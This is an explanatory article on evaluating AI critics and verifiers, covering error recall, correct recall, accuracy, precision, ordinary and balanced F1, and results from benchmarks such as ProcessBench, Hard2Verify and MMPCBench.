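# Measuring AI critics by two rates: catching errors and accepting correct solutions

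## Two ways a checker can be wrong

An AI critic, also called a checker or verifier, is a model that judges whether a solution to a problem is correct. The solution might be a mathematical proof, a program, a financial spreadsheet or a whole scientific paper, and another AI model usually wrote it. Some critics give a single verdict on the whole solution, and others give one for each step.

A critic can accept work that contains an error or reject work that is correct. These two mistakes are largely separate. A critic could avoid one of them entirely by accepting everything or rejecting everything, but it would be useless. Evaluators therefore measure both how often a critic catches errors in work that contains them and how often it accepts correct work. They disagree about whether and how to combine the two rates into a single score.

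### Critics and their uses

Much of the terminology comes from work on mathematical reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested two types of model on 3,400 mathematics solutions in which human experts had marked the earliest error. The first type, a process reward model, is trained to score each step of a solution, and the evaluator sets a threshold for how bad a score must be before the step counts as wrong. The second is a general language model prompted to go through the solution and point out where it fails. Process reward models are expensive to train because they need a correctness label for every intermediate step, whereas a model that scores only the outcome needs one label per solution (*A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025). The distinction between the two types matters little for measuring mistakes, because once the threshold is set, both either accept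 an item or flag it, so the word "critic" can cover both.

AI critics were originally meant to help people supervise AI on tasks they find hard to judge for themselves, a problem called scalable oversight. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write criticisms of summaries. Human evaluators who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws.

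That use has since grown a good deal. AI systems now produce candidate proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a critic that filters out bad candidates before an expert reads them. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they ran it on. AI peer review of scientific papers reached production scale in 2026, according to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026).

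In other settings, nobody looks at the verdict. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding it whenever a checker passes its answer, so the checker's mistakes directly affect what the model learns. In rejection sampling, which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) examines, a model keeps producing solutions until the critic accepts one. Critics also grade AI agents on benchmarks. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies critics that decide whether an agent's investment-banking work meets each of about a hundred criteria per task.

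### The four possible outcomes

Every item is either erroneous or correct, and the critic either flags it or accepts it. This gives four cases.

| True state of the item | Critic flags it | Critic accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous | caught error | miss |
| Correct | false alarm | correct acceptance |

Each of the two rates comes from one row of the table:

- **Error recall** is the share of truly erroneous items that the critic flags: caught errors divided by the sum of caught errors and misses.
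- **Correct recall** is the share of truly correct items that the critic accepts: correct acceptances divided by the sum of correct acceptances and false alarms.

A critic with an error recall of 80% misses 20% of errors, and one with a correct recall of 95% raises a false alarm on 5% of correct items. The error share, which statisticians call prevalence, is the fraction of items in the set that are actually wrong. It does not depend on the critic.

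A miss can be subtle. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,860 expert-labeled steps from AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The experts marked the step as wrong, but the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap.

False alarms often occur when a critic enforces a requirement that isn't part of the task. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote programs to check other agents' work. For a customer-service task about closing a credit card, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools. The list left out a harmless look-up query that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions in the test set.

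Some critics accept too much and others reject too much, so watching for a single fault isn't enough. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker models they tested in 2025 accepted nearly every step, so correct recall approached 100% while error recall fell towards zero. Yin and colleagues found the reverse in October 2026. The checkers that 19 models wrote rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions, but accepted only between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid ones. Because the first study prompted models to judge directly and the second had them write code, the two results don't show that critics have changed over time. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar split within reinforcement learning in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example when "0.5" appears in place of "1/2".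 Language models acting as judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones, with some exceptions.

The two rates also trade off against each other. If an evaluator lowers the level of suspicion needed for a flag, the critic catches more errors but raises more false alarms. A similar tradeoff can appear between models. In *MMPCBench* (2026), a test of how well models object to flawed inputs, models that caught more flaws could also raise more false alarms on valid inputs.

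One rate can change while the other stays nearly the same, which is probably the best reason to measure both. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers judged work that came with a record of how it was done. As the record became more detailed, the overseers still caught more than 99% of the planted errors. But in one arm of the study, the share of correct work they rejected rose by 21 percentage points, an increase that an evaluator counting only caught errors would have missed.

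### The trouble with "positive"

Different papers use opposite names for the same rates. The terms "true positive" and "false positive" depend on which class is called positive, and some researchers on critics choose correct solutions while others choose incorrect ones.

Pandit and colleagues treat correct solutions as the positive class, so their true positive rate is the critic's accuracy on correct items and their true negative rate is its accuracy on erroneous ones. Nie and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers medical image questions, use the same convention. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, instead treat wrong answers as the positive class, so their recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic catches. Dücker and colleagues likewise compute their main score on the criteria that an agent failed to meet. *When Verification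 Fails* (2026) counts a true positive when the verifier rejects an incorrect solution for the right reason.

| Plain name | Where "positive" means a correct solution | Where "positive" means an error |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall | true negative rate, specificity | true positive rate, sensitivity, recall |
| Correct recall | true positive rate, sensitivity, recall | true negative rate, specificity |
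| Miss | false positive | false negative |
| False alarm | false negative | false positive |

This confusion can lead a developer to seriously misjudge a critic. Suppose a critic has a reported false positive rate of 10%. Gupta and Joshi call it a false positive when a checker rewards a wrong answer, so under their definition the critic accepts one in ten wrong answers. Under the definition in the right-hand column of the table, it rejects one in ten correct solutions.

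Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" in yet another sense. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, and also had each AI reviewer read copies without planted errors. Their rate is the share of objections to these clean copies that turn out to be unfounded. It divides by the number of objections, whereas a false alarm rate divides by the number of correct items. Dividing by objections makes sense because a real preprint may well contain mistakes that nobody planted, and a reviewer who finds one deserves credit. But a reviewer could raise an unfounded objection to most papers and still have a low rate, if it also raised many valid ones.

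Both conventions are reasonable, because people naturally call whatever they are looking for positive, whether that is a fault or a valid proof. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that swapping the labels only swaps the two rates, so no information is gained or lost and the problem is only one of naming. Some other scores, such as precision (the share of a critic's flags that are right), do become different quantities when the labels swap. The names "error recall" and "correct recall" avoid the issue because each includes the class it refers to.

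### Why accuracy moves when the critic does not

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. It also hides the two rates the most, and a short derivation shows how.

Take a set of $N$ items with error share $s$. There are $sN$ erroneous items, and the critic judges a fraction of them correctly that equals its error recall. There are $(1-s)N$ correct items, and there the fraction is its correct recall. Adding up the right verdicts and dividing by $N$ gives

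$$\text{accuracy} = s \times \text{error recall} + (1-s) \times \text{correct recall}.$$

So accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates, and the weights depend only on the set of items. If $s$ goes up by one percentage point, accuracy changes by one hundredth of the difference between error recall and correct recall. Only a critic whose two rates are equal has the same accuracy on every mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

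The extreme case is a critic that accepts every solution without reading it. Its error recall is 0 and its correct recall is 100%, so the formula reduces to $1-s$. If 100 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, it judges 900 correctly, an accuracy of 90%. If 760 of 1,000 are wrong, the same critic judges 240 correctly, an accuracy of 24%.

Such differences between sets arise even when the people who build a benchmark try to prevent them. Zheng and colleagues drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers from each of four sources of problems. Their experts then read the steps and found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right final answers for the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and in 51.8% of those for the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. As a result, the overall share of solutions containing an error differed between the sets.

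| ProcessBench subset | Erroneous solutions | Correct solutions | Error share | Accuracy of a critic that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 52% | 48% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 59% | 41% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 66% | 34% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 76% | 24% |

Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that this critic copes worse with harder mathematics.

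On other sets, a checker that accepts everything can have reasonable accuracy. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, 66.3% of the criteria are met, so a checker that always answers "met" is 66.3% accurate but finds none of the failures. They chose another main score for this reason. Nie and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, a critic that rejects everything. Valid solutions to open research problems are rare, and if 2% of the candidates are valid, such a critic is 98% accurate but misses every valid solution.

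Some real critics come close to accepting everything or rejecting everything. Two averages that Pandit and colleagues published for GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026, imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. Since 42% of the steps were wrong, its accuracy was about 63%, only five points higher than if it had accepted every step. Yin and colleagues found that most false alarms in the records they analysed came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, whether correct or not.

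The formula can also put a poor critic above a good one. GPT-6-astra had the best overall score of the 19 models in Yin and colleagues' main comparison, with an error recall of 94.6% and a correct recall of 67.4%. If those rates held on a set where 10% of solutions are wrong, its accuracy would be 70%, against 90% for a checker that accepts everything. On a set where 76% are wrong, its accuracy would be 88%, against 24%. Where errors are rare, a checker with many false alarms does give more wrong verdicts than one that never objects, but this doesn't show which of them can tell a good solution from a bad one.

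Error recall and correct recall escape this problem because each looks at one class only. Doubling the number of wrong solutions in a set leaves both rates where they were, as long as the added errors are about as hard to spot as the old ones. (That condition can fail.)

### The origin in diagnostic testing

Medical statisticians worked on the same problem in the 1940s. A diagnostic test can miss an illness or find one in a healthy person. In *Cost-Utility as a Measure of the Efficiency of a Test*, Berkson (1947) argued that one must judge such a test by both how well it identifies the people who belong to a category and how many others it wrongly puts there, rather than by a single index.

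Three years later, Youden (1950) argued for a single index in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*. He wanted to give medical researchers an objective way to decide whether modifying a test had improved it, or whether two tests really differed. His index, now known as Youden's J, is the sum of the two rates minus 1, and is zero for a test that cannot tell the ill from the healthy. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had published the same formula in 1884, in an article on measuring the success of predictions. In 2025, Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argued for applying Youden's J to language models that judge other models' answers.

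These measures carry over from medical testing because the two problems have the same structure. The critic corresponds to the test and an error in a solution to the illness, so error recall is what physicians call sensitivity, and correct recall is what they call specificity. In both fields, the mix of cases in a study rarely matches the mix in practice. For example, three-quarters of the solutions in a benchmark may be wrong because its builders chose hard problems, while a developer may use the critic on a model that errs one time in ten.

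The labels used to judge an AI critic may be wrong, as they may be for a diagnostic test. Youden wondered how sure an experimenter can be that the healthy controls are really healthy. Zheng and colleagues had to discard about 30% of their solutions during annotation, largely because even with five experts, no three gave the same verdict.

Berkson and Youden disagreed about what to report, and seventy years later there are four positions. Lin and colleagues, and Dücker and colleagues, use ordinary F1 on the errors, which combines error recall with precision and so depends on the error share. Zheng and colleagues use balanced F1, the harmonic mean of error recall and correct recall, which drops sharply when either rate is low. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the arithmetic mean of the same two rates, which ranks critics exactly as Youden's J does. Nie and colleagues stay closer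 to Berkson. They set a limit on false alarms and measure how many errors a critic can catch within it, without averaging the two rates.

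## Scores that depend on how common errors are

Engineers who screen solutions with a critic have to check each flagged solution for a mistake, so they care what share of the flags are right. This share is the critic's precision, and like accuracy and ordinary F1, it depends on how common wrong solutions are. This dependence gives the engineers a reason to use such scores, because a critic that serves them well on a set full of errors may waste most of their time on a set with few. Collot and colleagues, among others, regard the dependence as a defect.

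### Precision and the error share

In a set with error share $s$, the flags consist of caught errors and false alarms. Caught errors make up a fraction $s \times \text{error recall}$ of all items, and false alarms make up a fraction $(1-s) \times (1 - \text{correct recall})$. So

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s \times \text{error recall}}{s \times \text{error recall} + (1-s)(1-\text{correct recall})}.$$

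Suppose a critic catches 90% of errors and accepts 90% of correct items. If 100 of 1,000 items are wrong, it catches 90 errors and raises 90 false alarms, so half of its flags are right. If only 10 are wrong, it catches 9 and raises 99 false alarms, so a reader has to check about twelve flagged items to find one error.

| Error share | Accuracy | Precision | Ordinary F1 | Ordinary F1 of a critic that flags everything |
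|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 90% | 97% | 93% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 64% | 18% |
| 1% | 90% | 8.3% | 15% | 2% |

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that an item is wrong, multiplied by the ratio of error recall to the false alarm rate. This critic's ratio is 9, so when 1% of items are wrong (odds of 1 to 99), the odds that a flag is right are 1 to 11. For half of its flags to be right at that error share, the critic would need a ratio of 99. With the same error recall, that means false alarms on only 0.9% of correct items.

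There is a similar case for accuracy when a miss and a false alarm are about equally harmful. A team then wants as few wrong verdicts as possible, and accuracy on its own mix of items measures the share of verdicts that are right. At an error share of 1%, that team would do better to accept everything than to use the critic above, which gives ten times as many wrong verdicts.

### What ordinary F1 adds

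Precision alone is easy to raise, since a critic can flag only the most blatant errors. Ordinary F1 therefore combines it with error recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{error recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{error recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{caught errors}}{\text{errors} + \text{flags}}.$$

The number of correct acceptances doesn't appear in the second form. This helps when errors are rare, because correct items then dominate accuracy.

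*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports both accuracy and F1 for a version of Llama-3-70B trained to check its own solutions step by step. The model solved 91.7% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, so a critic that accepted every solution would have been 91.7% accurate. The trained critic was only slightly more accurate, at 92.3%, but it caught 58% of the wrong solutions and had an F1 score of 55.7. A version trained only to correct solutions, without any critique data, was still 90.8% accurate, but it caught just 11% of the wrong solutions and had an F1 score of 16.6. The models are long out of date, but the example shows why someone looking for rare errors would prefer F1 to accuracy.

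Comparisons between sets are less safe. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the corresponding critic had an accuracy of 72.2% and an F1 of 69.7. By accuracy, then, the GSM8K critic did better, and by F1 the MATH500 critic did. The published precision and recall imply the following rates:

| | Error share | Error recall | Correct recall (implied) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8% | 58% | 95% | 56 |
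| MATH500 | 42% | 74% | 72% | 70 |

The MATH500 critic had a higher published F1 than the GSM8K critic, 70 versus 56, because its set contained more errors (42% versus 8%). If each critic kept its two rates, the GSM8K critic would have the higher F1 at either error share: 71 versus 70 at 42%, and 56 versus 31 at 8%.

### The critic that flags everything

A critic that flags every item has an error recall of 100%, and its precision equals the error share. Its ordinary F1 is therefore

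$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}.$$

When 76% of items are wrong, as in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, a critic that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.86 if only the verdict counts. A critic with both rates at 90% would score 0.93, only seven points more than this worthless one. Flagging everything is also the best policy for a critic that can't tell right from wrong, because if it flags a random fraction $q$ of items, its F1 is $2sq/(s+q)$, where $s$ is the share of items that are wrong, and this rises with $q$.

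Lin and colleagues chose F1 on wrong answers for CriticBench, a set of 3,825 answers to reasoning and coding questions, partly to deal with class imbalance. A critic that accepts every answer scores zero on this measure, but a critic can still score well by flagging every answer. About 52% of the answers are wrong, so flagging all of them would score 68.1. Of the 17 models in the 2024 study, only GPT-4 beat that score in all three settings. GPT-3.5 beat it in one, and the other 15 models never did. The study instead compares its models with a coin toss, which scores 50.8.

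The coin-toss score also differs between types of task. It is 57.1 for mathematics, where 66% of the answers are wrong, and 40.5 for algorithmic tasks such as counting objects, where 34% are. This affects the study's conclusion that models are better at judging answers than at producing them in mathematics and code, but worse in algorithmic tasks. The study compares an F1 score for judging with an accuracy for producing. The models produced correct answers 35% of the time on average in mathematics and 65% in algorithmic tasks, so a coin toss would also appear to judge answers better than the models produce them in mathematics, and worse in algorithmic tasks. There may still be a real difference, since GPT-4 scored 35 points above the coin toss in mathematics and 23 points above it in algorithmic tasks. But the published comparison can't separate such a difference from the effect of the error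 share.

Differences in F1 can also reflect how readily a model flags answers. When Lin and colleagues asked the small model Vicuna-13b for only a verdict, it flagged 22% of the answers and had an F1 of 41.0. When they also asked for an analysis, it flagged 4.8% and had an F1 of 11.8. If both scores pool all the answers, they imply that just under 70% of its flags were right in each case, and that the score fell because it flagged fewer answers.

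A critic can have a high F1 and still reject many correct solutions, so choosing critics by F1 can favor one that makes results worse. In *Critic-CoT*, the version with the highest F1 on MATH500, 76.5, had completed only the first of two training stages. It caught 94% of the wrong solutions, but the published figures imply that it also rejected roughly half of the correct ones. When this version revised the solutions it had flagged, the share of problems it solved fell from 53.2% to 41.2%, probably because it rewrote many solutions that had been right. The fully trained version had a lower F1, 69.7, but revision left its results about the same.

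### Bringing the correct items back in

One possible repair is to compute a second F1 with correct items as the positive class and average the two. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, did this for critics that judge single steps of mathematics solutions. Most of their test solutions are correct ones into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. They began with F1 on wrong steps, which they call negative F1, but were concerned that a model's bias toward one verdict could distort it. Their PRMScore is a weighted sum of negative F1 and F1 on correct steps. They describe the weights as designed to separate the models as far as possible, and equal weights reproduce the published scores:

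| Model | F1 on correct steps | Negative F1 | Mean of the two | Published PRMScore | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 46.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 79.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 90.8 | 29.3 | 60.05 | 60.1 | 83.8% |

Accuracy would rank ReasonEval-7B above GPT-4o, reversing their order by PRMScore. The PRMScore ranking is more sensible here, because GPT-4o caught 58% of the wrong steps and ReasonEval-7B caught only 21%. About 16% of the steps are wrong, so a critic that accepted every step would be 84% accurate, slightly better than ReasonEval-7B.

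PRMScore still depends on the share of steps that are wrong and on how closely a critic's flagging rate matches that share. Song and colleagues give random guessing a score of 50, but when 16% of steps are wrong, flagging by coin toss would score about 43. Flagging a random 16% of steps would score 50, although it is no better at telling wrong steps from correct ones. The same effect can put real models in the wrong order. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, flagged 61% of the wrong steps and 49% of the correct ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. MetaMath-13B flagged 6% of each, but its PRMScore is higher, 49.4 against 47.0, mainly because it flagged few steps on a set where most steps are correct.

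Another approach averages the two rates, weighting each by the size of its class. In *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a critic that looks up similar solved problems before it judges a step. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a critic must also locate the earliest wrong step. Besides the benchmark's usual score, they reported a weighted arithmetic mean because the two classes differ in size. This mean is the same as accuracy, so it changes with the share of solutions that contain errors in the same way.

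The figures also need care. Anyone can recompute the weighted mean on Omni-MATH from Zheng and colleagues' published solution counts and the two rates Zhu and colleagues give for each model.

| Model, on Omni-MATH | Rate on erroneous solutions | Rate on correct solutions | Published weighted mean | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetrievalPRM-7B (their own) | 52.8% | 62.7% | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.6% | 90.9% | 55.1 | 49.7 |
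| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 15.9% | 94.2% | 55.6 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 14.2% | 73.0% | 34.8 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.9% | 98.3% | 48.9 | 24.4 |

The published score for the paper's own model is right, but the scores for the other four are too high, two of them by more than 20 points. These mistakes favor the competing models, so they don't inflate the paper's main result, but they do hide how badly some of the competitors did. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted nearly everything, and its recomputed score of 24.4 is about what a critic would get on this subset without reading anything. From the published score alone, a reader might take it for a middling critic.

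### Tests that contain only flawed items

When the error share is 100%, there are no correct items, so a critic cannot raise a false alarm. Its precision is always 100%, and its accuracy equals its error recall. A critic that flags every item therefore gets a perfect score.

The main test in *MMPCBench*, published in August 2026, is of this kind. It consists of 3,146 questions, most with images, that each contain a flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing picture. The basic measure is how often models point out a flaw without being told to look for one. The overall score is harder to game because judges also grade whether the model identified the actual flaw and responded usefully, so a vague complaint would earn little. But neither score counts objections to sound questions.

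The researchers therefore added a second test with 639 pairs, each made up of a valid question and a flawed version of it. They didn't take the validity of the original questions for granted, and kept only those that two validators had both judged sound. Seven models, all from 2025, have complete results, including these four:

| Model | Flaws detected | False alarms on valid questions | Precision | F1 |
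|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 66.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 96.2% | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 96.8% | 54.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 96.4% | 40.0 |

Qwen3-VL-235B scores far higher than the other models on flawed questions, but it also flags almost one in five valid questions, about twelve times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of its lead comes from flagging more questions of every kind, but not all of it, since it flags flawed questions three times as often as valid ones.

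Half of the questions in the pairs are flawed, so a model that complained about every question would get an F1 of 66.7, just above the best model's 66.3. F1 on the pairs therefore doesn't settle which model is better. *MMPCBench* uses the flawed-only test for its main ranking and the paired test as a supplementary check. The paired test seems a better basis for the main ranking when an assistant's users mostly ask sound questions.

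One of Song and colleagues' nine categories contains only correct solutions, to check that critics accept different routes to the same answer. MetaMath-13B, which caught 6% of wrong steps overall, scored 99.5 in this category, above the human score of 96.2. The category is a useful test for false alarms, but it also counts for a third of a broader "sensitivity" score. That score is 73.1 for the critic ReasonEval-34B, and would be 61.0 without this category.

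### Reporting the error share, or changing it

Defenders of these scores can reasonably reply to most of the objections above that the problem is leaving out the error share. A reader who knows the share can calculate the F1 of a critic that flags everything and compare a published F1 with it.

| Set | Error share | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1 on errors among the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
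| Zheng, Lou and colleagues, GSM8K | 8% | 15 | 56 |
| Song and colleagues, single steps | 16% | 27 | 48 |
| *MMPCBench*, paired questions | 50% | 67 | 66 |
| Lin and colleagues, all tasks | 52% | 68 | 86 |

A score of 48 in the second row is more impressive than one of 66 in the third.

Better still, an evaluator can recompute precision or F1 at the error share they expect in use. This requires both rates, but precision, error recall and the error share are enough to recover the missing one:

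$$\text{correct recall} = 1 - \frac{s}{1-s} \times \text{error recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

F1 and the share of solutions with errors are not enough to recover a critic's two rates, because many pairs of rates give the same F1. If a paper publishes only F1, readers can't work out how the critic would score on their own data, where errors may be more or less common.

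Recomputing F1 for a different share of flawed questions can change which critic looks best. If 10% of questions were flawed, Qwen3-VL-235B's F1 would fall from 66 to 36, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's would fall from 56 to 52. About a quarter of Qwen's flags would then be right, compared with about three-quarters of Claude's. The two models have equal F1 scores when roughly 25% of questions are flawed. By this measure, Claude is probably the better choice for a company that screens mostly sound questions, and Qwen for one that screens mostly flawed questions.

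Even if both rates carry over unchanged to the new setting, the evaluator may not know the error share there, especially if the reason for using a critic is to find errors. In that case it makes sense to report the score for a range of error shares.

Precision estimates are also less certain when errors are rare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised 10 false alarms on 639 valid questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 2.9% for its false alarm rate. Across that interval, precision on the paired test stays above 90%, but at an error share of 1% it ranges from about 12% to 32%, even if the error recall is exactly right. To predict how useful a critic's flags will be where errors are rare, an evaluator needs many correct items, which a benchmark designed around errors often lacks.

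## The harmonic mean of the two rates

Balanced F1 depends only on error recall and correct recall, not on the error share:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{error recall} \times \text{correct recall}}{\text{error recall} + \text{correct recall}}.$$

A critic scores zero on balanced F1 if it accepts everything, because it catches no errors, or if it flags everything, because it accepts no correct work. On an error-heavy set, the ordinary F1 of a critic that flags everything can reach 86. Two mathematics benchmarks, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, report balanced F1 and both rates for every critic, so readers can check what the score captures and where it is misleading.

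### ProcessBench

ProcessBench (Zheng et al., December 2024) uses solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. These models divided their work into steps in very different ways, so another model re-split every solution into logically complete steps. A critic has to name the earliest wrong step, so error recall on this benchmark counts an error only if the critic also locates it.

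Each of the four subsets gets its own balanced F1, and a critic's overall score is the plain average of the four. Zheng and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to balance two kinds of bad behavior, being overly critical and being unable to identify errors. They tested six process reward models and 19 prompted language models, and both faults turned up. These are five of the prompted models on OlympiadBench:

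| Model | Error recall | Correct recall | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% | 87.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 54.6% | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.1% | 99.1% | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% | 1.5% | 2.8 |

Balanced F1 ranks Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at the bottom, although each scores high on one of the two rates. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted nearly all of the 339 correct solutions, the highest rate of any model and ahead of o1-mini, but it found only about 14 of the 661 errors. Llama-3.1-8B objected to nearly everything, so it caught slightly more errors than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B but accepted only about five of the correct solutions.

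Accepting too many solutions was the more common fault. Ten of the 19 prompted models accepted more than 90% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, and nine of those ten located fewer than 40% of the errors. The exception, o1-mini, also had the best overall score, 87.9. The best process reward model scored 56.5. All of these models are long out of date.

### Hard2Verify

By 2025, the best models could write much stronger solutions than those in ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues therefore collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems, nearly all from recent olympiads, and published them as Hard2Verify in October 2025. Experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong, including any that relied on an earlier mistake.

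The 29 critics in the study, 23 prompted language models and six process reward models, judged single steps, whole solutions, and the position of the first error. Pandit and colleagues introduced the name "balanced F1" to prevent confusion with ordinary F1. They report it next to the arithmetic mean, because the arithmetic mean reflects average performance and the harmonic mean penalizes a gap between the rates. On single steps, the results included these:

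| Model | Error recall | Correct recall | Arithmetic mean | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 94.4% | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 94.5% | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 97.5% | 70.6 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 98.2% | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 98.4% | 54.3 | 18.4 |

Across all 23 prompted models, correct recall stayed between 84% and 98%, but error recall ranged from 10% to 79% because the weaker models accepted nearly everything. The ranking by balanced F1 is therefore close to a ranking by error recall. It also roughly follows how well the models solve hard problems themselves, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need some baseline solving ability before it can check such work at all.

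Good results on ProcessBench did not carry over to Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench but scored 2.5 on finding the first error in a Hard2Verify solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest process reward model at the time, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score on single steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick answers from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

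Some process reward models had the opposite fault and rejected too many correct solutions. A solution passes only if the critic accepts every step, so a single false alarm is enough to reject a correct one. Skywork-PRM-1.5B accepted 75% of correct steps. If its false alarms were independent, a correct nine-step solution would pass about 7% of the time. It actually accepted 12% of the correct solutions and rejected 93% of the flawed ones.

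### Later users and newer scores

Others have since adopted the score. The evaluation tool EvalScope includes Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and aggregates results with balanced F1. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applies the same score to verdicts on whole proofs, including those in Hard2Verify.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a small model to criticize each step of its own solution as it writes. They chose the harmonic mean because it penalizes critics that do well on one class and fail on the other. Their model had this imbalance after the first stage of training, when it accepted 98.8% of its right answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded correct verdicts changed these rates to 89.8% and 42.6%. Balanced F1, averaged over five sets of problems, rose from 20.0 to 56.1.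 The arithmetic mean of the two rates would have risen by only 11 points, from 55.1 to 66.2.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) used balanced F1 to guide how it built a critic for advanced proofs, and tested the critic on 94 held-out examples. Adding more expert annotations raised error recall to 79.8% but lowered correct recall, because most of the added proofs were invalid. Adding verified correct proofs brought correct recall back up to 81.4%, for a balanced F1 of 79.1. The final version judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are "correct". This raised error recall from about 77% to 85%, and the published scores imply that it lowered correct recall by only about two points. Balanced F1 reached 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

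Two recent papers report ProcessBench scores far below o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) reports an average of 36.8 for its best critic, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports 44.9. Both papers test ways to train small critics without human labels for each step, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best critics of 2026 can do.

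Newer studies that use Hard2Verify mostly report other measures instead of balanced F1. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 mini on it and reports precision and recall for errors. Nie and colleagues report error recall under a limit on false alarms. In October 2026, their critic with a trained error validator caught about 82% of flawed solutions without rejecting any correct ones. Those rates would give a balanced F1 of about 90, close to the 89.5 that GPT-5 scored on whole solutions a year earlier.

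### From the two means back to the two rates

A short formula links the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean. Let $A$ be the arithmetic mean of the two rates and $d$ half the gap between them, so that the rates are $A+d$ and $A-d$. Their harmonic mean $H$ is then

$$H = \frac{2(A+d)(A-d)}{(A+d)+(A-d)} = \frac{A^2-d^2}{A} = A - \frac{d^2}{A}.$$

Balanced F1 is the arithmetic mean minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the two rates. GPT-5's rates on Hard2Verify steps are about 16 points apart, so its penalty is 0.7 points. GPT-4.1's are about 84 points apart, and its penalty is 31.5 points. The choice of mean makes little difference for a critic with similar rates.

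The formula also works backwards. If a paper publishes both means, then

$$d = \sqrt{A(A-H)}.$$

GPT-4.1 has an arithmetic mean of 56.17 and a balanced F1 of 24.66. Half the difference between its two rates is therefore $d = \sqrt{56.17 \times 31.51} \approx 42.07$, so the rates are about 98.2% and 14.1%.

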